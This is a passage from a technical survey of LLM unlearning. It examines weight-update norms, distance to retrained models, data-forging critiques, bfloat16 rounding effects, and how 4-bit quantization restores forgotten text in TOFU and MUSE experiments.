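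Ratios per matrix are therefore safer for comparing different models, although some rescalings still change them. Normalization also multiplies each channel by a learned factor. Doubling that factor and halving the matching column of the next matrix leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes the matrix's ratio. Such rescalings don't affect a comparison of two methods that start from the same original model, because the scale of $\theta_0$ is then fixed.

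### What the spectral norm adds

The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm both depend on a matrix's *singular values*, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm combines all of them, while the spectral norm is just the largest:

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}, \qquad \|W\|_2 = \sigma_1$$

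The relative spectral norm, $\|\Delta W\|_2 / \|W_0\|_2$, compares the largest possible effect of the update with that of the original matrix.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random weights with an RMS size of $s$ has a Frobenius norm of about $4{,}096\,s$ but a spectral norm of only about $128\,s$, because the weights spread their effect over all directions. An update that acts in a single direction has equal Frobenius and spectral norms, so an update with 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm, or about $41\,s$, has 32% of its spectral norm. Trained matrices usually have a few unusually large singular values, which would lower the 32%, but the two percentages can still differ greatly.

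LoRA updates can be large by this measure. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used LoRA to adapt a pretrained network to predict brain activity. The largest singular value of the update was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix. No comparable figure seems to exist for the unlearning methods considered here.

The spectral norm ignores every singular value except the largest. An update that acts equally strongly in 2,048 directions has the same spectral norm as one that acts in a single direction, but its Frobenius norm is 45 times as large. Choi and colleagues aim for a training step of this broad kind, with all its singular values equal. Such a step can have a large L2 norm and still have a modest effect on any one input. The spectral norm also describes a worst case, and real text may never produce the input that the update changes most.

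### The distance covered in learning the facts

On TOFU, one can also compare the distance covered in unlearning with the distance covered in the fine-tuning that taught the model about the invented authors. If $\theta_p$ are the weights before that fine-tuning, the ratio is

$$\frac{\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|}{\|\theta_0 - \theta_p\|}$$

A value of 1 means unlearning moved the weights as far as the fine-tuning did, though not necessarily in the opposite direction. This measure has the advantage of leaving out most of what pretraining put into the weights. It does not work for WMDP, where the knowledge comes from pretraining.

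Chen and colleagues do not report the fine-tuning distance, but their results allow a rough estimate. The original and retrained models both start from $\theta_p$, so their two fine-tuning distances add up to at least the distance between the models. For the 1B model and the 10% forget set, the models are 3.26 apart. If the two fine-tuning distances are about equal, each is at least about 1.6. GA's update of 1.31 was then at most about 80% as long as the fine-tuning it was meant to partly undo.

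### How far away is the retrained model?

The retrained model is a more direct basis for comparison. The next table gives that model's distance from the original model in Chen and colleagues' TOFU runs. The other columns show each method's update norm divided by that distance.

| Model and forget set | Distance to retrained model | GA | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1% | 2.78 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
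| 1B, 5% | 2.98 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1B, 10% | 3.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 3B, 1% | 4.76 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 3B, 5% | 4.99 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 3B, 10% | 5.28 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The retrained model was 1.7 to 10 times as far from the original as the unlearned models were. Judging by the distances, this gap may have an explanation other than the four methods stopping far too early.

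The 1% forget set has two authors and the 10% set has twenty, yet the distance to the retrained model was only 17% larger with the 10% set on the 1B model and 11% larger on the 3B model. If the missing authors were the main cause of this distance, leaving out twenty should have produced a much larger distance than leaving out two. Extending the trend to an empty forget set gives a distance of about 2.7 for the 1B model and 4.7 for the 3B model, so a model retrained on all 200 authors might well end up almost that far from the original.

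The likely reason is randomness in training. Fine-tuning goes through the data in small, shuffled batches, and removing even two authors changes which examples share a batch. The early steps then differ slightly, which changes the gradients of all later steps. Chen and colleagues fixed the random seed, but that does not prevent this, because the same seed gives different orders for datasets of different lengths.

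Fine-tuning the pretrained model again on all 200 authors with a different seed, then measuring how far the result is from $\theta_0$, would show how much of the distance is due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not run this control. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes the case for the same control with test scores. It repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error suggests. Differences between recipes mean little without knowing this spread, and the same is true of distances between weights.

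Other work on fine-tuning supports the idea that chance can produce long distances. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, LoRA updates from two seeds had a cosine of only 0.026. The two tuned models were 1.4 times as far from each other as each was from the starting point, as expected for equally long updates at right angles. Yet the changes in their predictions had a correlation of 0.93. LoRA is an extreme case because it starts from a random matrix $A$ that changes little in training and largely fixes the direction of the update. Full fine-tuning has no such random start, so updates from two runs should be more similar.

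How much more is uncertain. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up close together and in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, while models trained from random weights end up farther apart and in different basins. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks, runs from one pretrained model may settle in any of a few basins. If a retrained model ends up in a different basin from the original, the distance between them may have little to do with the forget set.

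### Judging unlearning by distance to the retrained model

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, proposed to judge unlearning by how close it brings the weights to those of a retrained model, $\theta_r$. They call the remaining distance the *verification error*:

$$v = \|\theta_u - \theta_r\|$$

Their main argument is that a small verification error $v$ guarantees other desirable properties. Two models with identical weights give identical outputs, and their outputs on any fixed dataset converge as $v$ approaches zero. Under some assumptions about training noise and the unlearning method, a small average error also means that unlearning and retraining produce similar probability distributions over final weights.

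Computing $v$ requires a retrained model, and anyone who has one no longer needs to unlearn. Thudi and colleagues therefore derived an estimate that does not need it. To a first approximation, training adds up the gradients of all the examples at the starting weights, so one can remove an example by adding its gradient back. The error that remains comes mostly from the example's effect on later steps. They estimate it as

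$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \|w_t - w_0\| \cdot \bar\sigma \cdot \frac{t-1}{2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of training steps, $w_0$ and $w_t$ are the weights before and after training, and $\bar\sigma$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The estimate grows with the distance covered during training, so in this theory a model that moved further while learning is harder to restore exactly. Across 160 set-ups with image classifiers, the correlation between $e$ and $v$ was about 0.9.

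A further test added a training penalty that kept the weights closer to their starting point. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, $v$ fell from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92%. When training moves the weights less, the original and retrained models also end up closer together, so the lower value does not by itself show more thorough removal. A fair test would compare $v$ with the distance before any unlearning, $\|\theta_0 - \theta_r\|$.

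On TOFU, an unlearning method could easily do worse in that comparison than leaving the model unchanged. For the 1B model and the 10% forget set, the unchanged model is at a distance of 3.26 from the retrained model. If GA's update of 1.31 were at right angles to the direction of the retrained model, $v$ would be $\sqrt{3.26^2 + 1.31^2} = 3.51$. The update would reduce the distance only if the cosine between the two directions exceeded $1.31/(2 \times 3.26)$, or 0.20. That would be hard to achieve if much of the distance comes from the order of the training data, which no unlearning method tries to reproduce.

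Thudi and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their tests by leaving out one batch and retraining on the rest in their original order, so reshuffling could not add to the distance. The same design would improve the comparison on TOFU, although rounding errors would still cause some variation between runs.

They also acknowledge several limits of the measure. A large $v$ does not prove that two models behave differently, because reordering the neurons of a network changes its weights but not its outputs. In their tests, $v$ also did not track privacy. Its correlations with a score for how confidently an attacker can tell that an example was in the training data were −0.29 and −0.02 on two image datasets. They also had no scale for deciding when $v$ is small enough.

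A month later, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included two of the same researchers, rejected the whole approach. It argues that weights cannot show which data produced them. A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore replace every batch in the training record that contains the unwanted example with one that does not. The altered record would lead to practically the same weights, so the unchanged original model would already count as a retrained one. The paper calls this *forging* and concludes that only an audit of the procedure can establish that a developer has unlearned something.

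Later work casts doubt on how well forging works in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks do not match gradients closely enough to escape detection. Many substitute batches may exist in theory, but they are hard to find because they must also consist of valid training examples. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier evidence that small rounding errors grow during training and prevent an exact match, and its own analysis also points to fundamental limits on forging.

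These replies make fraud less of a worry, but distance to a retrained model is still not a good definition of forgetting. In Choi and colleagues' TOFU runs with the 1B model and the 10% forget set, the original and retrained models had the same utility, 0.61, but differed sharply in how much of the forget set they had memorized. Chen and colleagues' distance of 3.26 for the same benchmark and model size does not separate this difference in memorization from the effects of chance.

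## How the change is spread over single weights

A norm combines the changes to all the weights into one number, so it cannot show whether unlearning moved every weight slightly or a few weights a lot. Suppose a model has a million weights. An *even* update moves each weight up or down by 0.0001. A *concentrated* update moves 100 weights by 0.01 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have an update norm of 0.1 and an RMS change of 0.0001.

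Some simple statistics tell them apart:

- The *mean absolute change* averages the sizes of the changes without squaring them: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$.
- A *quantile* is the size that a given share of the changes does not exceed. The median is the 50% quantile.
- The *unchanged share* is the proportion of weights with $\Delta_i = 0$.
- The *effective share* measures concentration:

$$s = \left(\frac{\text{mean absolute change}}{\text{RMS change}}\right)^2$$

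If some weights change by the same amount and the rest don't change, $s$ is the share of weights that changed. When the changes are unequal, $s$ is smaller than that share. The last column of the table shows an update with the same norm whose changes follow a bell curve, which is a useful baseline for real updates.

| Measure | Even | Concentrated | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
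| Mean absolute change | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Median change | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% quantile | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Unchanged share | 0% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Effective share | 100% | 0.01% | 64% |
| Part of the squared norm due to the largest 1% of changes | 1% | 100% | 8% |

The concentrated update's mean absolute change is a hundredth of the even update's, but its largest single change is a hundred times bigger.

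The effective share cannot exceed the share of weights that changed. This sets a lower limit on the RMS change when a study reports only the mean and the unchanged share:

$$\text{RMS change} \geq \frac{\text{mean absolute change}}{\sqrt{\text{share of weights that changed}}}$$

### Histograms of the weight values

An older study compared the distribution of the weights themselves with that of a retrained model. Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-Neo 125M on school science questions. They then made it forget some of the examples, using gradient ascent and two methods of their own. Both of these rely on an estimate $\hat H$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, computed on the data to be kept:

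$$\Delta_{\text{Fisher Removal}} = \gamma\,\hat H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Fisher Forgetting}} = (\mu\sigma^2)^{1/4}\,\hat H^{-1/4} \odot M$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, $M$ is random noise, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the strength. Fisher Removal performs gradient ascent but moves the weights less in directions where the loss on the remaining data curves sharply. Fisher Forgetting replaces the gradient with noise, which is also weaker in those directions.

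Gu and colleagues sorted the last layer's weights into 40,000 bins by value. They compared each unlearned model's histogram with the retrained model's using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 1,176,792 for gradient ascent, 4,174 for Fisher Forgetting and 425 for Fisher Removal.

A divergence above a million is practically impossible between ordinary probability distributions, so these scores were probably computed from the raw counts in the bins. In that case they grow with the size of the layer, and only their ratios are informative. Gradient ascent's score is about 2,800 times Fisher Removal's, which suggests that gradient ascent shifted the layer's weights far more. But the study gives no score for the original model, so it does not show whether any of the methods brought the histogram closer to the retrained model's.

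A histogram also doesn't show which weight has which value. Shuffling all the weights in the layer would ruin the model without changing the histogram. To see how an update is spread, one has to subtract each weight in one model from the same weight in the other.

### Setting the change for each weight

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* takes direct control of the spread. Its method, PerTA, starts from the pretrained weights $\theta_p$. Fine-tuning a copy on the forget set alone gives weights $\theta_f$, and the difference $\theta_f - \theta_p$ is called the *task vector*. Plain task arithmetic subtracts this vector from the original model. PerTA first multiplies each entry by its own factor $w_i$:

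$$\Delta_i = -w_i\,(\theta_{f,i} - \theta_{p,i}), \qquad w_i = \frac{|g_{F,i}|^\tau}{|g_{F,i}|^\tau + |g_{R,i}|^\tau}$$

PerTA computes the gradients $g_F$ and $g_R$ only once, from the forget set and the retain set respectively. The formula here omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent $\tau$ is 1 in PerTA-grad and 2 in PerTA-fisher. If a weight's forget gradient is three times its retain gradient, the factor is 0.75 with PerTA-grad and 0.9 with PerTA-fisher. If the retain gradient is three times the forget gradient, the factors are 0.25 and 0.1. No factor exceeds 1, so PerTA's update is never longer than the plain task vector.

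The paper also tested simpler ways of changing the task vector. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% forget set:

| Update | Model utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task vector | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Smallest entries set to zero | 0.483 | 0.049 | 0.136 |
| Every entry halved | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA-grad | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
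| PerTA-fisher | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| Retrained model | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

Halving every entry recovered as much utility as PerTA did, so most of the gain in utility seems to come from making the update shorter, whichever weights it affects. PerTA's choice of weights did help with forgetting. Its extraction strength on the forget set was slightly lower than with halving, and its answers were closer to the retrained model's in a statistical test. The test's log p-value (ideally 0) was −1.1 for PerTA-grad, −1.7 for PerTA-fisher and −2.8 for halving. A uniform factor also worked well only when it was set to the right value.

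Deleting the smallest entries made little difference. The setting, 0.5, probably means deleting half of all entries. If so, the small effect fits the bell curve, where the smaller half of the changes contributes only 7% of the squared norm.

The paper plots the task vector and the factors for the query, key and value matrices in two early, two middle and two late layers. The early and late layers have more factors close to 0 or 1 than the middle ones, where forget and retain data more often influence a weight about equally. The researchers suggest that this is because the two sets differ in names and wording, which early layers handle, and in meaning, which late layers handle, but not in grammar, which middle layers handle. The paper gives no counts or quantiles for these plots. The plots also describe an update made by training on the forget set and subtracting the resulting weight change,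 so they do not show how GA, NPO or RMU spread their changes.

### A GradDiff update, weight by weight

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, give some of the missing figures for GradDiff. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the news articles from MUSE, unlearned part of them over ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and compared all the weights before and after:

- The mean absolute change was 2.97 × 10⁻⁵.
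- The largest change was 1.65 × 10⁻², more than 500 times the mean.
- 82.98% of the weights were identical to the last bit.

Only 17% of the weights changed, so the median change is exactly zero. The weights that did change moved by 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average. By the inequality above, the RMS change was at least 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the update norm over the model's 6.74 billion weights was at least 5.9. The mean square change cannot exceed the largest change times the mean change, so the norm was below about 58.

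The changes reached every layer. Mishra and Mehreen also rounded the weights of both models to a uniform grid with a spacing of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, and between 8% and 26% of the weights in each layer had different rounded values in the two models.

The GradDiff model in the paper's results collapsed even though its update left 83% of the weights unchanged. Its score for knowledge of the retain set fell from 53.9 to 0.7.

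GradDiff is also unlikely to have left 83% of the weights unaffected, because its loss depends on nearly all the weights. Mishra and Mehreen also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient so that even weights with small gradients move noticeably. The number format is a more likely explanation for why so many weights appear unchanged.

### What bfloat16 can store

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring storable values, the *quantization step*, grows with the weight's size. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) puts the step between 1/256 and 1/128 of that size. If a weight starts at a storable value, rounding removes any change smaller than half a quantization step.

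The next table shows what bfloat16 would record if weights of different sizes each moved away from zero by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, GA's average RMS change on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Size of weight | Quantization step | True change | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.001 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| about 0.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| about 0.02 | 12.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
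| about 0.1 | 48.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

The result is different if the original weights are in 32-bit format and one rounds both models only for the comparison. The original weight may lie anywhere between two storable values, so a small change sometimes carries it over a rounding boundary. For a weight near 0.02, this would happen about 20% of the time, and the change would then appear as a full quantization step of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The mean absolute change would be about right, but 80% of such weights would seem unchanged, and their measured RMS change would be 2.2 times the true value.

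How much a weight changes also depends on whether rounding happens once, when the developer saves the finished model, or after every training step. Standard mixed-precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up. Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives 20 updates of 10⁻⁵ in the same direction. With a master copy, it moves by 2 × 10⁻⁴, which rounds to two quantization steps in the saved bfloat16 model. Without the master copy, rounding cancels each update and the weight never moves.

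Singh measured this loss on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. During training, he copied the weights before every hundredth step and counted how many the step left unchanged. Without a master copy, at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights disappeared, rising to at least 96% for one model, SmolVLA, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With a master copy, at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's weights stayed the same in a step. The master copy also raised SmolVLA's success rate on a set of tasks from 4.3% to 49.3% at the lower learning rate, though neither version had finished learning.

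Leaving out the master copy may therefore change an unlearning run's results as well as its weight statistics. Mishra and Mehreen report using bfloat16 mixed precision, but not whether they kept a master copy or which format they saved the models in. The term "mixed precision" does not guarantee a master copy, since Singh found instructions for a popular robotics library that used the term for a setting that kept no master copy for most of the weights.

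### Sparse updates in other kinds of fine-tuning

Researchers have also studied this question in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged. This suggested that reinforcement learning needs to change only a small part of the network.

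In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that the count used one fixed tolerance for weights of all sizes. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, for example, a weight of 0.001 could move by a full quantization step and still count as unchanged. Their own test treats two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one, which is the same as checking that all bits match. On a newer set of models, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as one would expect if rounding had hidden many small changes.

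Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied single training steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In models from three families, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step. The master copy of the weights was in 32-bit format, so changes too small to show in bfloat16 could still accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding should hide 95% to 98% of the changes in a single step.

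Zhu and colleagues think rounding only amplifies a real pattern. Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated or reordered some matrices before training, the overlap in those layers dropped to the chance level.

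Rounding could still be the main cause despite this evidence. The runs started from the same weights, so changes would survive rounding most easily in the same small weights in every run. The overlap would then exceed chance even if each run spread its true changes evenly. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small. A better baseline would account for each weight's size.

GradDiff leaves 83% of weights unchanged, which is within the range for reinforcement learning and far above the range for supervised fine-tuning. Rounding may explain this, because unlearning also tends to use low learning rates and short runs.

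### Do the largest changes fall on small weights?

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict, which they attribute to small weights needing smaller changes to register. For unlearning, the only comparable figures come from an informal student project on Llama-3.1-8B. They deserve little trust, since the forum where the student posted the project rejected it and the write-up gives the number of authors in TOFU as 450 instead of 200. The project reports mean normalized changes of about 1.3 to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for RMU, 2.3 to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ for GradDiff and 4.9 to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ for SimNPO, but doesn't explain the normalization. The weights that changed most were 1.9 to 7.6 times as likely as average to be among the smallest 10%.

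Rounding alone could produce ratios of this size. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 and unlearning moves each one by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, saving the result in bfloat16 erases the change in all but the weights smaller than about 0.0078. These make up 30% of the total and include all of the smallest 10%, so that 10% is 3.3 times as common among the changed weights as in the whole model.

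Training without a master copy makes the effect stronger. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical AdamW update is no larger than 10⁻⁵ and cannot change a weight larger than 0.0039. Only the 15% of weights below that limit can change, and they can move far over many steps, so the largest changes all fall on small weights and the ratio rises to 6.5. The 15% is close to the 17% of weights that changed in Mishra and Mehreen's run, but the match may be a coincidence, since real weights do not follow a single bell curve.

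Rounding may not be the only reason the changes are concentrated in small weights. To test this, a researcher could repeat the unlearning run with a 32-bit master copy, save both models in 32-bit format and subtract them at that precision. If the concentration disappears, it came from rounding. Converting the same two models to bfloat16 and counting again would show how much saving alone contributes, and another run without a master copy would show the effect of rounding at every step. For LoRA, calculating $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ directly in 32-bit format is safer than subtracting merged matrices saved in bfloat16.

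Another control takes less compute because it needs no further training. One adds random changes with the same RMS size to all the original weights, rounds the result to bfloat16 and computes the same ratio. If the unlearning method mainly changed small weights, its ratio would have to be above this baseline. The control rounds only once, at the end, so it is a fair comparison only for runs that kept a master copy of the weights.

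## When a change is too small to survive quantization

Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This step is called quantization. A 4-bit format has room for only 16 different values, and in the simplest scheme each weight $w$ goes to the nearest multiple of a quantization step $q$:

$$Q(w) = q \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{q}\right), \qquad q = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

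Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the largest absolute weight in the group that shares the step. The group may be a small block of weights or a whole matrix. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 16 times as large.

If the quantization step is 0.01 and unlearning raises a weight from 0.01234 to 0.01236, both values round to 0.01. A change of 2 × 10⁻⁵ affects the rounded value only if it moves the weight across a boundary, such as 0.015. If the weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, this happens to 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 0.2% of them. Several papers conclude that the quantized unlearned model is practically the same as the quantized original, so the forgotten knowledge comes back.

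### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

The argument comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (a different group from the one behind NPO). They applied GA and NPO to the models that MUSE provides, Llama-2-7B for the news articles and ICLM-7B for the Harry Potter books. They tested each method alone and with each of two retain terms. One is ordinary training on the retain set, which turns GA into GradDiff. The other is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

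The table shows how closely the models' continuations of forget-set passages match the true text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
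| GA with KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Forgetting survived 8-bit quantization. At 4 bits, the four unlearned news models scored 31.5 on average, 92% of the quantized original model's score. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report that at full precision, models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and at 4 bits they kept 83%.

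Utility also moved back towards the original model's. On news, it rose from 23–39 at full precision to 46–49 at 4 bits, close to the quantized original's 48. On books, RMU had reduced utility to zero, but at 4 bits it was 41.8, and the score for reproducing the text rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to restore both scores unless the unlearning was fragile. GA without a retain term stayed at zero on both forgetting and utility.

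AWQ and GPTQ are more advanced 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding errors, but they gave nearly the same results on news. Results were less uniform on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. GA's score on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 46.1 to 64.6, but NPO's rose only from 46.2 to 48.9.

The paper gives two different full-precision scores for some methods on the books data. For GA with a KL penalty, one table lists 13.0 and another lists 23.8. Both list 75.6 at 4 bits, so the recovery is large whichever full-precision score is correct.

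Zhang and colleagues proposed making the changes larger. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, and trains only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. On the books, it lowered the 4-bit scores for GA and NPO with a KL penalty to about 16, and the other two to zero. But with a KL penalty, 4-bit utility also fell, from about 51 to 35, and GradDiff with SURE scored zero on a test of general factual knowledge. The researchers also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

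### QUAIL: counting the weights that change

Mishra and Mehreen tried to confirm the explanation by looking at the weights themselves. They first bound the average change per weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_i| \leq \eta\, T\, C$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T$ the number of epochs and $C$ an upper limit on the gradient. The formula should count training steps instead of epochs, because each epoch has many steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent, not the AdamW optimizer they used. Still, their average change of 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ is far below half of any realistic 4-bit step.

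They then rounded the original and the GradDiff model in the same way and counted the weights with equal rounded values:

| Precision | Quantization step for the whole model | Equal values, one step for the whole model | Equal values, one step per tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% | 99.94% |

The 100% at 4 bits means little, because a few extreme weights determine the step of 0.268, while typical weights in such a model are around 0.02. Nearly all of them would round to the same one or two values regardless of what unlearning had done, and the resulting model would be unusable. Mishra and Mehreen ran their tests of behaviour on models quantized with standard software, which uses much smaller steps, so the behavioural results and the rounding results describe different quantized models.

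In those tests, GradDiff's score for reproducing forgotten news text rose from 0 to 24.4 at 4 bits, and its utility jumped from 0.7 to 49.0. The proposed remedy, also called QUAIL, adds a *hinge loss*. On forget examples, it penalizes the model whenever one of its logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) is within 0.5 of the original model's:

$$L_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - |z'_k - z_k|\big)$$

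Here $z$ and $z'$ are the logits of the original and unlearned models, and $K$ is the number of logits. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in a logit without any of them crossing a rounding boundary. This contradicts the idea behind the formula, that a sufficiently large difference in logits requires weight changes that cross these boundaries.

The results on news don't support the remedy either. In the best setting, the 4-bit score was 24.2, practically the same as without the hinge loss, and most other settings were worse. In a few settings, the score rose almost not at all between 16 and 4 bits, but those models had hardly forgotten the text. One went from 34.4 to 35.7, while the quantized original model scored 36.2.

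### Rounding preserves the average change

None of these papers makes the following calculation, which casts doubt on the step from "most weights are unchanged" to "the update is gone".

Take a million weights, spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, and raise each by 2 × 10⁻⁵. The changes add up to 20. With a step of 0.01, only 2,000 weights cross a boundary, but each of them then moves by a whole step of 0.01, and these changes also add up to 20. In general, a weight crosses with probability $|\Delta_i|/q$ and then moves by $q$, so its expected change is

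$$\frac{|\Delta_i|}{q} \times q = |\Delta_i|$$

Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones and leaves the average change the same. As long as both models use the same quantization step, every weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves in the direction of its original change.

A change to a weight survives quantization when it carries the weight across a rounding boundary, so neither half a step nor a full step is a threshold for survival, although papers often treat one or the other as one. With a step of 0.01, a weight that moves from 0.01499 to 0.01501 crosses a boundary after a change of 0.2% of a step, while a weight that moves from 0.0051 to 0.0141 covers 90% of a step and still rounds to 0.01. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, report that changes survive 4-bit quantization in 0.7% of weights for GradDiff, 0.9% for NPO and 5.6%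 for their own method, which trains only selected layers. But they counted the weights that moved by at least half a step, which misses smaller changes that cross a boundary. They also report a median change of 1.18 times half a step for their method. If so, more than half the weights moved by at least half a step, which is hard to reconcile with 5.6%.

Rounding adds noise. In the best case for the update, every weight's change of 2 × 10⁻⁵ pushes the output in the same direction. The next table shows this case for one output of a matrix that sums 4,096 inputs, each 1 or −1. It compares the effect at 4 bits with the effect at 8 bits, where the rounding step is 16 times smaller.

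| | 4 bits, step 0.01 | 8 bits, step 0.000625 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that round to a new value | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Average shift of the output due to unlearning | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Typical deviation from that average | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Typical error from rounding all the weights | 0.18 | 0.012 |

At 4 bits, only about eight of the 4,096 weights change, but the output still shifts by the same amount on average. The last row is the error that quantization causes with or without unlearning. At 8 bits, this error is much smaller than the effect of unlearning, but at 4 bits it is more than twice as large.

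The 8-bit results support this reading. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of the weights had the same 8-bit value before and after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues used the same method, benchmark and type of model, and GradDiff's score at 8 bits was still zero. Their quantizer probably had smaller steps, but even with a step of 0.001, an average change of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would leave about 97% of the weights unchanged. Forgetting can evidently survive even when nearly all the weights round to their old values.

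The assumption of an even spread is only approximate. With a step of 0.0167, it predicts that 0.18% of weights would change at 8 bits, but in the same count 0.81% did. Since each of those weights moved by at least one step, the average absolute change was over four times as large after rounding as before.

The assumption fails completely if the original weights lie on the rounding grid, for example because the developer started from a quantized model. Rounding then erases any change smaller than half a step, and the original argument is correct.

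### Lost update or fragile forgetting?

If the average change survives, something else has to explain why the text returns at 4 bits. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, blame the rounding error itself. They treat it as a small displacement $\varepsilon$ of all the weights and approximate its effect on the unlearning loss $L$:

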